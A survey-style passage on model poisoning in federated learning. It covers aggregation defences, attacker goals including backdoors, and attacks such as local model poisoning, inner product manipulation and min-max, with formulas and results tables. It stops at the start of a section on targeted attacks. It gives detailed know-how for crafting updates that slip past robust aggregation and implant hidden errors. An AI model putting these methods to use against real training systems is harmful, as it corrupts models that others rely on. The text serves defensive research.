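# Model poisoning attacks on federated learning: untargeted and targeted goals, and attacks planned by reinforcement learning

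## Federated learning, its attackers and their goals

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, which may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting change to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phone photo albums and keyboards, whose useful training data include everything a person types, even passwords. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards among the products that use federated learning. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) adds credit-risk prediction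 at the Chinese bank WeBank and a drug-discovery project of more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

To protect privacy, the server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training, and whoever controls a client can send any numbers. In model poisoning, an attacker sends crafted updates to corrupt the shared model. Some attackers want the model to get worse at everything, while others want it to make one specific error, such as misreading a road sign whenever it carries a certain sticker, and otherwise work as well as before. Many attackers maximise the damage from a single round of training, but some researchers have since used reinforcement learning, a method for learning sequences of decisions, to plan attacks over hundreds of rounds.

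### One round of federated averaging

The server treats a neural network as one long vector w of numbers, the network's parameters. Suppose there are K clients and client k holds a dataset Dₖ of nₖ examples. Round t of federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, runs as follows.

1. The server draws a random set Sₜ of clients and sends them the current model wₜ. Drawing only some of the clients is subsampling, and the share drawn is the subsampling rate.
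2. Each client in Sₜ trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. On a small batch of examples it computes the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. It repeats this over one or more passes through Dₖ and ends with a local model wₖ.
3. The client sends the server its update, gₖ = wₖ − wₜ.
4. The server combines the updates into one with an aggregation rule, Aggr. In FedAvg this is an average in which client k has the weight nₖ/n, where n counts the examples of all clients in Sₜ.
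5. The server computes the new model, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · Aggr(gₖ for k in Sₜ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The next round starts from wₜ₊₁.

Some researchers have clients send gradients instead of changes. The server then subtracts the aggregate instead of adding it, but the method is otherwise essentially the same. McMahan and colleagues started from this case. If every client takes exactly one gradient step, averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the resulting models. They then let each client take many steps between rounds, because a phone has computing power to spare but a slow and intermittent connection. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient per round.

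Subsampling limits an attacker to the rounds in which the server draws a malicious client. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, point out that the number of malicious clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, as does the number of aces in a hand of cards. In a typical research simulation, Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, use 100 clients by default, 20 of them malicious, and the server draws 10 per round for 1,000 rounds. On average two of the ten are malicious, but about one round in ten has none and about one in nine has four or more. Deployed systems on phones are far larger. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

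### The server's defences

Plain averaging offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client can dictate the result of any weighted average with fixed non-zero weights. Take m equally weighted updates, of which g₁ to gₘ₋₁ are honest, and let U be any vector that the attacker wants the server to apply. The attacker sends

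mU − (g₁ + … + gₘ₋₁),

and the average comes out as exactly U. The recipe requires the attacker to know everyone else's updates, which a real client does not. The danger survives without that knowledge, though: late in training honest updates are small, so a single hugely magnified update swamps them.

Distributed-systems researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, and most defences against poisoning come from work on Byzantine failures. These defences replace the average in step 4 with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far a few false updates can move the result.

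Under Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed and named after a Bulgarian khan who made war on the Byzantine Empire, the server keeps one update and discards the rest. It assumes that at most b of the m updates are malicious. For each update gᵢ it finds the m − b − 2 other updates closest to gᵢ and adds up the squared distances:

score(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the m − b − 2 nearest gⱼ.

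The update with the lowest score becomes the aggregate. The score leaves out the most distant updates because two colluding clients could defeat a sum over all of them. One would send a very distant vector, which moves the centre of the group away from the honest updates, and the other would send the new centre, which then has the lowest total. The proof for Krum requires 2b + 2 < m and assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose spread is small relative to the length of the true gradient. With ten updates in a round, the condition allows at most three malicious ones, and the simulation with 20 malicious clients in 100 exceeds that limit by chance in about one round in nine. The assumption of a common distribution is even less reliable, because people type and photograph different things, so honest updates follow different distributions.

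Two other rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, work on each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. For the median, the server takes the median of the values that the clients sent for each parameter. For the trimmed mean, it sorts those values, drops a fixed fraction β at each end, and averages the rest. If five clients propose to change a parameter by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 50, the plain mean is 10.88, the median is 1.1, and the trimmed mean with one value dropped at each end is 1.2. Both rules limit the outlier's influence but don't remove it, because its presence changes which honest values end up in the middle. Yin and colleagues showed that some influence is unavoidable. With m clients holding s examples each, and a fraction α of them malicious, no method can in general guarantee an error smaller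 than the order of α/√s + 1/√(sm), at least for strongly convex problems (those whose error surface is a single bowl). The first term is the error due to the malicious clients, and it never reaches zero while they are present. Much of the later attack literature exploits this margin with small, repeated pushes.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole and is the point z that minimises the sum of distances Σ αₖ‖z − gₖ‖, where αₖ is the client's weight. The ordinary mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so more distant updates pull it harder, whereas distance adds no pull on the geometric median. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses the fact that the geometric median stays bounded as long as the corrupted updates carry less than half the total weight. Its method also works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol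 used in many deployments that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Krum in its usual form cannot run under this protocol because it needs the individual updates. Pillutla and colleagues compute an approximate geometric median from a few secure averages, which takes about three times as much communication as FedAvg.

Norm clipping is the simplest defence of all. The server sets a threshold τ and shrinks any update longer than τ to that length before averaging:

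g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/τ).

Clipping does not change the direction of an update. Sun and colleagues studied this defence on handwritten digits, where nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds, so a threshold of 3 barely affected ordinary training. They also tried adding a little random noise after clipping, a technique borrowed from differential privacy, which normally uses much more noise to hide any one person's data.

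All of these rules judge updates by comparing them with one another. Cao and colleagues argue that this is their basic flaw, because any client might be malicious and the server has nothing it can rely on. In FLTrust, their own rule, the server collects a small clean dataset, the root data, and trains on it each round to produce an update g₀ of its own. Each client's update then receives a trust score, the cosine of the angle between it and g₀, with negative values set to zero:

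TSₖ = max(0, cos(gₖ, g₀)).

The server rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and takes the average weighted by trust scores. An update that points away from the server's own therefore has no effect, and magnifying an update does not help the attacker. With fewer than 100 root examples and 40 to 60 per cent of clients malicious, Cao and colleagues trained models as accurate as FedAvg models under no attack. Their tests included attacks optimised against FLTrust, but these maximised the deviation of one round's aggregate, so the results do not show what an attacker planning over several rounds could do. The method also needs root data reasonably similar to the clients' data.

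The remaining defences act on the final model, after aggregation. Such a post-training defence is a function h that turns the final model w into a repaired model h(w). One such defence is pruning. A hidden error is often stored in units of the network that ordinary inputs hardly use, so the defender runs clean data through the model and removes the units that stay inactive. Neuron clipping keeps the units but limits how strongly each can activate, so that no pattern in the input can produce an abnormally large signal. Both need some clean, representative data, and Avent and colleagues object that a server in federated learning often has none.

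*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) groups defences against hidden errors by whether they act before, during or after aggregation, and reports that robust aggregation and post-training repair have complementary weaknesses. Post-training repair easily handles attacks whose updates deviate little from honest ones, but it struggles to undo large deviations without harming the model's ordinary performance. This is a reason to combine defences, and it is also why a serious test of an attack has to include more than one.

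### What an attacker can do and know

An attacker gets into the system by registering fake clients or compromising real ones. Researchers generally assume that the server is honest. They also usually assume that malicious clients collude, which makes them considerably more dangerous than the same number acting separately.

Attackers differ in what they can change on a malicious client. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples, for instance by relabelling every 1 as a 7, and the client then trains on them honestly. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Pillutla and colleagues formalise this distinction using Φ(w, D), the result of honest training from model w on data D. If the attacker alters the data once, before training begins, the client computes Φ(w, D′). If the attacker can read the current model and alter the data again in each round, the client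 computes Φ(w, D″(w)). In model poisoning, the attacker can replace Φ with any function.

Model poisoning includes data poisoning as a special case, since an attacker can always train on bad data and submit the resulting update. When Avent and colleagues wrote, it was an open question how closely bad data could imitate an arbitrary update, and they suspected that model poisoning is strictly stronger. But they also noted that corrupting what a phone records may be much easier than rewriting the software that computes its update, so an attacker might control many more data poisoners than model poisoners.

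How often an attacker can act depends on the setting. When a server trains across hundreds of millions of phones, it is unlikely to select the same phone twice in a training run. In a consortium of twenty hospitals, most clients take part in every round, so one malicious member can adjust its attack continually.

Attackers also differ in what they know, and assumptions about this vary enough to change how one should read a result. Blanchard and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything, including the honest clients' updates in the current round. Cao and colleagues do the same for the strongest attacks they test. *Hammer and Anvil* likewise proposes an adversary that sees the honest updates and adapts to them. A defence that withstands such attackers also withstands weaker ones, which makes them useful for proving a defence sound but less useful for estimating the danger to a real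 system.

A white-box attacker knows the server's method but not the other clients' data. In Li and colleagues' attack on overall accuracy, the attacker knows the aggregation rule, the learning rate, the subsampling rate, the number of clients and the number of rounds. A black-box attacker does not know the server's defence. Avent and colleagues instead call an attacker white-box if it can read the model's parameters, which is easy in federated learning because the server sends the model to every client it selects. It is much less clear whether an outsider could learn the aggregation rule of a commercial system, and attacks that assume this knowledge depend heavily on it.

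### What an attacker wants

Honest training aims at a model with a low average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is on one example. Write f(w, Dₖ) for the mean loss of model w over the data of client k. The server wants to minimise

F(w) = (1/K) Σₖ f(w, Dₖ).

An untargeted attack aims to maximise F(w), or equivalently minimise −F(w), which is the opposite of the training goal. The attacker does not care which mistakes the model makes. On a task with ten equally common classes, such as recognising digits, the attack has fully succeeded if accuracy falls to about 10 per cent, the level expected from random guessing.

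In a targeted attack the attacker picks certain inputs x₁, …, xᵣ and the wrong answers c₁, …, cᵣ that the model should give for them, and minimises

(1/r) Σⱼ ℓ(w; xⱼ, cⱼ)

while trying to keep F(w) low. A standard example in the field is a classifier that labels green cars as birds and gets all other cars right. Nobody needs to tamper with the photograph of a green car for this to work. The error is attached to a property that some inputs have anyway.

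A backdoor attack is a targeted attack with a switch. The attacker chooses a trigger, say a small pattern of pixels in one corner of an image, and a label c*, and wants the model to answer c* whenever the trigger is present. Sun and colleagues, like Avent and colleagues, use "backdoor" for targeted attacks in general. The narrower sense, with a trigger, is the one that fits the attacks planned by reinforcement learning, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, state the goal formally. Each malicious client copies part of its data, stamps the trigger on the copies and relabels them c*. Let U be the clean data of all clients and U′ these poisoned copies. The attacker minimises

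λF(w, U) + (1 − λ)F(w, U′), with λ between 0 and 1.

The first term is the loss on ordinary inputs, and the second is the loss on inputs with the trigger, measured against the attacker's label. At λ = 1 the attacker behaves like an honest participant, and at λ = 0 only the backdoor counts. The attacker cannot compute the first term exactly because most of U is on other people's devices, so it estimates the term from the malicious clients' own clean data. Two numbers describe the outcome. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and backdoor accuracy is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's label.

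Several attackers with different aims may also be at work in one system. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, consider M₁ malicious clients that pursue a backdoor and M₂ that pursue untargeted damage, and write their joint goal as minimising

(1/M₁) Σ f(w, Dᵢ′) − (1/M₂) Σ f(w, Dᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the backdoor clients and their poisoned data and the second over the untargeted clients and their clean data. No term here protects main-task accuracy, and the second sum actively pushes it down. As a plan for a single attacker this would be odd, since the damage would draw attention to the backdoor. It makes more sense as a description of what a defender may face, and a hard one, because settings tuned against one type of attack can interfere with a defence against the other.

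These categories overlap. Avent and colleagues observe that an untargeted attack that spares a small group of users is close to a targeted one, and that a targeted attack ruins the whole model if the chosen feature is present in every input. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, add partial corruption, where the attacker lowers accuracy on one class without caring which wrong answers the model gives. They also count free-riding as poisoning. A free-riding client poses as an honest participant to obtain the finished model without doing its share of the training, which slows training but does little harm to the resulting model.

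### Why a backdoor must leave the rest of the model intact

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the model is put into use, and a new model has to pass inspection first. According to Avent and colleagues, engineers usually test candidate models on standard datasets or held-out clients, check the best one by hand, compare it with the old model on live devices, and release it in stages so that they can withdraw it if it behaves badly. A backdoored model with poor main-task accuracy would fail one of these checks. If its accuracy is normal, the inspectors have little evidence of the backdoor, because their test inputs don't contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Sun and colleagues give this as the reason targeted attacks are harder to detect than untargeted ones.

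An untargeted attacker aims to lower the model's accuracy, and succeeds by denying the operator a usable model, even if the operator notices. The harm is limited in the systems that Avent and colleagues describe, because models still in training do not serve users. If engineers catch the attack before release, they lose days of training and perhaps the project, but users keep the old model.

An untargeted attacker can let the model fail conspicuously, but each malicious update still has to get through the aggregation rule. Under Krum or a median, this means it has to resemble the honest updates around it. A backdoor attacker has to disguise the updates and also keep the backdoor from being noticed in the finished model.

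### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time. An agent in some situation, called the state, chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state according to a transition rule, which may involve chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Today it is usually a neural network. The agent learns by trying actions and adjusting its policy towards those that led to more reward, with the aim of collecting the most reward in the long run.

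The formal model behind this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and often a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Federated learning fits this description well. The state in round t is the current model wₜ together with the malicious clients that the server has drawn, and the action is the set of updates they send. The transition covers everything else before the attacker's next turn, including the honest clients' training, the server's aggregation and the next random draw. The reward measures progress towards the attacker's goal. If the server keeps track of how each client behaved in earlier rounds, the state has to include some of that history, an extension that Li and colleagues suggest but leave for later work.

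The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, settles how much the future counts. The agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where rₜ is the reward t steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one; with γ = 0.9 it counts for less than a hundredth of one per cent. At γ = 0 only the present step matters, and that is the situation of a myopic attacker, who picks each update for its effect on the current round. A long-horizon attacker may accept less damage now in order to bring the model into a condition where later updates do more. When the number of steps is fixed in advance, one can also leave out the discount and add up the rewards as they are.

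Two training algorithms recur in this literature, both suited to actions that are continuous quantities, such as the size of an update. TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) trains two networks to predict the long-run reward of an action and improves the policy using the lower prediction. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) improves the policy directly from recent experience, in small steps that keep the new policy close to the one that gathered the experience.

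Both need many trials, but an attacker in a real federated system gets few because a malicious client can act only when the server selects it. The attacker therefore uses a simulator, a private imitation of the server and the honest clients, to practise as often as computing power allows.

Attacks can also target reinforcement learning itself. In federated reinforcement learning, the clients are agents, such as robots or vehicles, that jointly train a policy by sending policy updates to a server. Malicious clients can poison that policy just as they can poison an image classifier. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, devised such an attack and tested it on simple control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. In each round, the attacker fixes the direction of the malicious updates, then searches for the length that turns the aggregate as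 far as possible from its honest direction. This attacker optimises one round at a time and does not use reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* and *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, by contrast, the victim is an ordinary image classifier and only the attacker trains a policy.

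## Lowering overall accuracy one round at a time

In every round, an untargeted attacker can use whatever influence a robust aggregation rule leaves to false updates. For example, suppose seven honest clients propose to change a parameter by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and three malicious clients each send −10. The mean of the ten values is −2.27, so under plain averaging the parameter moves the wrong way. The median is 0.95, the average of the fifth and sixth values in order (0.9 and 1.0). Without the attackers it would have been 1.0.

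The attackers gain nothing from a value as extreme as −10. If they send 0.79, they still occupy the three lowest places, so the median is still 0.95 and the trimmed mean, with three values dropped at each end, is still 0.925. Outlier detection is also unlikely to flag 0.79, which is only 0.01 below the lowest honest value. Under Krum, 0.79 does more damage than −10. Krum rejects −10 and selects 1.0, but when the attackers send 0.79, their values are close to the lowest honest ones, and Krum selects 0.8.

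Even a fall from 1.0 to 0.95 can do damage, because an attacker can shift every parameter of the network at once and do so again in the next round. Late in training, honest values scatter on both sides of zero, so a shift of this size can reverse the direction of the step. Four attacks published between 2019 and 2021 use such small shifts. They differ mainly in how they choose the false values and in how much the attacker must know about the honest ones.

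### Local model poisoning

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treat each round as an optimisation problem. Let w be the global model that the server would compute if every client were honest, and w′ the model it computes under attack. For each parameter j, let sⱼ be +1 if honest training would raise the parameter in this round and −1 if it would lower it. In local model poisoning (LMP), the attacker chooses the malicious clients' models so as to maximise

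Σⱼ sⱼ(wⱼ − w′ⱼ).

The sum grows when a parameter that should have risen ends up lower than it would have without the attack, or when one that should have fallen ends up higher. Fang and colleagues also tried maximising the deviation from w regardless of direction. This also produced high error rates under Krum, but was much less effective against the median and the trimmed mean.

The trimmed mean and the median handle each parameter separately, which makes the attacker's problem easy. If honest training would raise a parameter, every malicious client sends a value below the smallest honest one. If honest training would lower it, they all send values above the largest. Fang and colleagues show that this is the best possible attack on the trimmed mean, and they also use it against the median. All values outside the honest range on the same side have the same effect, as with −10 and 0.79, so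 the malicious clients draw theirs from a band right next to that range. In the example, the band would run from 0.4 to 0.8.

Krum adopts one client's model whole, so the attacker has to get a malicious model selected. Fang and colleagues restrict the search to models of the form

w₁′ = wₜ − λs,

where wₜ is the current global model and s is the vector of all the sⱼ. Every parameter thus moves by the same amount λ against its honest direction. The attacker starts from a computed upper bound on λ and halves it until Krum selects the crafted model. The other malicious clients send near-copies, which improve its score. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each model by its distance to its 78 nearest neighbours. Nineteen of those neighbours are near-copies at almost no distance, so the crafted model only has to lie close to 59 honest ones.

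All of this assumes full knowledge, where the attacker sees every honest client's model. With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only the data on its own clients and the models they would honestly have sent. It averages those models to estimate s. Against the median and the trimmed mean, it also estimates each parameter's mean and standard deviation, then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean, which will probably fall outside the honest range. Against Krum, it simulates the selection using its own clients' honest models. The estimates are rough. In a test on handwritten digits with 100 clients, the attacker guessed the direction correctly for 76 per cent of the parameters. In Fang and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker knows the aggregation rule in both cases, so the partial-knowledge version corresponds to a white-box attacker.

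In the experiments, 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, trained neural networks, and all clients took part in every round. The table gives the resulting error rates on test images, in per cent. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST of clothing, and CH-MNIST of tissue samples from patients with colorectal cancer.

| Dataset | Aggregation rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
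|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 11 | 75 | 77 |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 6 | 14 | 23 |
| MNIST | Median | 6 | 28 | 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 16 | 90 | 91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 10 | 26 | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Median | 9 | 21 | 29 |
| CH-MNIST | Krum | 29 | 73 | 81 |
| CH-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 17 | 69 | 69 |
| CH-MNIST | Median | 17 | 57 | 63 |

Krum did worst throughout, probably because it keeps no honest contribution once it has selected a malicious model. On Fashion-MNIST its error reached 90 per cent, the level of random guessing. In most rows partial knowledge was nearly as damaging as full knowledge, which matters because no real client can see the others' models. Data poisoning did far less damage. On a reduced MNIST task, Fang and colleagues used ten days of GPU time to optimise 240 poisoned training examples. These raised the error under the three robust rules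 by at most two percentage points, whereas LMP with partial knowledge raised Krum's error from 23 to 85 per cent.

Fang and colleagues measured some of the attack's limits. It became effective only once malicious clients made up more than 10 to 15 per cent of the total. An attacker who guesses the wrong aggregation rule may achieve little. False models designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error unchanged at 14 per cent. A server also loses less accuracy if it tests the model after every round and keeps the best one. With the median as the aggregation rule, this reduced the error on MNIST under the partial-knowledge attack from 28 to 11 per cent.

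### Inner product manipulation

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, start from a gap in the theory of robust aggregation. Existing proofs bound the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient g, but the loss falls only if the aggregate also points broadly the same way as g, meaning that their inner product is not negative. Late in training g is close to zero, so an aggregate can be well within the proven distance and still have a negative inner product with g.

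In inner product manipulation (IPM), every malicious client therefore sends the honest mean reversed and multiplied by a positive number ε:

u = −ε · (g₁ + … + gₕ)/h,

where g₁ to gₕ are the honest gradients. The right ε depends on the rule. Against the median it should be large, so that the false values all land beyond the honest ones on the wrong side. Xie and colleagues give the example of honest values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two attackers who send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, and the parameter moves the wrong way. They prove that an attacker can do this, on average, when honest clients have a majority of one and each component of g is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where σ measures how much honest values vary. With 13 honest clients and 12 malicious ones, the threshold is about 0.29σ. As training converges g shrinks, while the variation between clients remains, so the attack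 becomes easier the better the model gets.

Against Krum, the attack needs a small ε so that the malicious updates form a tight cluster near the honest ones. If six honest values run from 0 to 0.5 and three attackers send −0.1, Krum selects −0.1. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but they scaled it to a large length, and Krum rejects that version.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 25 clients. Training with the median failed for every positive ε they tried, and training with Krum failed for values up to 1. The attack is demanding, however, because the attacker has to know the honest mean in the current round and control many of the clients. In the tests it controlled 12 of the 25 against the median and 11 against Krum, the most that each rule is supposed to tolerate.

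### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, removed the need to see honest updates. They assume that all clients draw their data from one distribution, so that each parameter's values follow a bell curve across clients. The attacker can then estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter from its own clients alone, and every malicious client sends

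μ + zσ.

The attacker picks z just small enough that some honest clients lie further out than its own value. Take 50 clients, 24 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients beyond its value to control the median. Baruch and colleagues set z at the point that 48 of 50 values fall below, which gives z = 1.75. But the two outliers have to come from the 26 honest clients. *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives a formula that counts only the honest clients, which puts z at about 1.4. In their experiments, Baruch and colleagues kept z at or below 1.5 anyway, to leave room for errors in the estimates.

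They used the same false update against every defence. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 59.6 per cent without an attack. With a fifth of the clients malicious and z = 1, the attack cut accuracy by 66 per cent of that value under Krum and by 45 per cent under the trimmed mean. The loss was 52 per cent under Bulyan, which first selects updates with Krum and then trims each parameter. Plain averaging lost the least, 28 per cent, because it dilutes small shifts. If 24 per cent of clients deviate by 1.5 standard deviations, the mean moves by only 0.36. A robust rule can instead treat the malicious cluster as the centre of the honest updates and discard honest values that differ from it. Plain averaging is still not a real option for the server, because a single client can ruin the average with one enormous update.

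Relying on a common distribution is a weakness for the attacker in federated learning, because clients' data differ. Larger differences make the attacker's estimates less accurate, but they also make a false update harder to detect.

### Min-max and min-sum attacks

*A Little Is Enough* and IPM are closer relatives than they look. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both as the honest mean plus a multiple of some harmful direction, which is the negative standard deviation in one case and the negative mean in the other. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, turn this form into a general recipe. The malicious update is

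u = ḡ + γp,

where ḡ is the mean of the honest updates that the attacker knows or can imitate, p is a fixed harmful direction, and γ is a number that the attacker makes as large as the defence allows. If the attacker knows the aggregation rule, it tests each γ on the rule itself. Under Krum, for example, it finds the largest γ at which Krum still selects u. Fang and colleagues' search stops at the first λ that works, whereas this one goes back up in ever smaller steps to find the limit.

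For an attacker who does not know the rule, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replace it with a general test of whether u looks normal. In the min-max attack, u may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

maxᵢ ‖u − gᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖.

In the min-sum attack, the limit applies to the sum of squared distances:

Σᵢ ‖u − gᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖².

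The min-sum condition is stricter and keeps u closer to the honest mean. This generally helps against Krum, which rejects distant updates, while the larger deviations of min-max do more damage under rules that average many updates. Both attacks work best when the attacker sees all honest updates, but an attacker who can't see them can instead use the updates its own clients would have sent without the attack.

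The choice of direction p matters. On MNIST under Krum, one direction (minus the mean, scaled to length 1) raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, while another (minus the sign of each component of the mean) lowered it by 24.1 points. To choose between them, the attacker runs a small simulation of the whole training process, for instance with 20 honest clients and 4 malicious ones, and uses the direction that lowers accuracy the most.

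The next table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 10 of 50 clients were malicious and the attacker did not see honest updates. Of the five attacks, only LMP and the tailored attack use knowledge of the aggregation rule.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | LMP | Tailored attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
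| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

Seeing the honest updates helped the attacker little. Under the trimmed mean, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 45.8 points with this knowledge and 45.0 without it. However, the clients in this test all drew their data from one distribution. On handwriting from 3,400 people, the accuracy loss under Krum fell from 30.0 points to 2.9 when the attacker had to guess the honest updates. Subsampling clients also weakened the attack. When the server drew 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients per round, the accuracy loss under the trimmed mean fell from 45.8 points to 14.0, because many rounds included too few malicious clients to matter.

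Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also broke a defence that Fang and colleagues had proposed against LMP. In that defence, the server computes the aggregate with and without each update, compares the two on a small test set, and discards the updates that do the most harm. If all malicious clients send enormous vectors, the underlying robust rule filters them out, so leaving out any one of them barely changes the aggregate. Malicious and honest updates then receive nearly equal scores, and the defence fails to discard some of the enormous vectors.

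### What later evaluations found

These numbers come from small networks and mostly from systems where at least a fifth of the clients were malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a model-poisoning attacker could realistically control at most about 0.01 per cent of clients in a large deployment. Even when they made 1 per cent of clients malicious, a share they call impractically high, models protected by robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings. Limiting the length of updates protected the model about as well as the more elaborate rules did.

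The ranking of the attacks has not been consistent either. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. On MNIST, *A Little Is Enough*, IPM and min-sum did the most damage. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging were LMP and two much cruder methods: sending random noise and reversing the sign of an honest update.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested LMP, *A Little Is Enough*, min-max and min-sum with 20 per cent of clients malicious. On MNIST under the trimmed mean, LMP was the strongest of the four and lowered accuracy by 21.3 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had measured a loss of under 2 points for the same attack, dataset and rule. The difference may be partly due to scoring, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr counted the best model from any round, while Mouri and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last tenth of training. An attack that ruins a model after it has learned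 well appears weaker under the first measure than under the second. FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed from root data, limited the losses on MNIST to about 8 points for the three attacks *XFED* tested against it.

The choice of MNIST also matters, because a defence that looks strong on it may have faced an easy test. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30 per cent used only this dataset, which they describe as intrinsically robust. An early experiment by Baruch and colleagues supports that description. When every client shifted all parameters by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1 to 82.4 per cent on MNIST and from 59.6 to 20.9 per cent on CIFAR-10.

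### What a one-round attack leaves out

In all four attacks, the attacker solves a new optimization problem each round. Fang and colleagues expected the deviations to accumulate over many rounds and found that they often do, but the objective does not reward accumulation. The attacker measures success by the distance or direction of a single aggregate and does not consider what the honest clients will do next.

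The honest clients then repair some of the damage by computing gradients on the corrupted model, which move it back towards lower loss. As a simplified example, suppose that honest training removes a tenth of the remaining error in some parameter each round, and that the attacker then adds 0.05. The error grows from zero to 0.05, then to 0.095, and levels off at 0.5, where the repair cancels the attack. To raise the error further, the attacker would have to add more each round, which the aggregation rule prevents, or steer the model to a region where honest training repairs it more slowly. A myopic attacker has no reason to prefer such a region.

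*PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises LMP and similar attacks for coordinating malicious clients within a round but not across rounds, so that part of their effect can cancel out. In LMP, the direction s depends on the current direction of honest training, which changes as the honest clients repair earlier damage.

A server may also remember earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues describe centred clipping, a defence designed with *A Little Is Enough* and IPM in mind. A small shift can pass for ordinary variation in any one round, yet still do harm if the attacker repeats it. The server therefore measures each update from the previous round's aggregate v and limits how far it can pull away:

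v_new = v + (1/m) Σᵢ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

Under this rule, the aggregate that an attacker produces in one round becomes the reference point for the next, so the attacker's best update in any round depends on what they plan to do later.

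## Implanting chosen errors and backdoors one round at a time

An attacker who wants the model to make one chosen error has to teach it something that no honest client is teaching it. The server averages the clients' updates, so if ten clients count equally and one has trained the error into its local model, the server applies only a tenth of that client's change. The honest clients also pull the model back towards the right answer, and they keep doing so after the attacker has gone. The first attackers magnified their updates. As servers began to clip and filter, later attackers looked for smaller updates, or updates that changed parts of the network where honest training would not undo them.

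### Boosting one client's update

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied a single malicious client that tries to make the model misclassify one image containing no trigger. In the main example, the image shows a sandal from Fashion-MNIST, and the attacker tries to have it classified as a sneaker.

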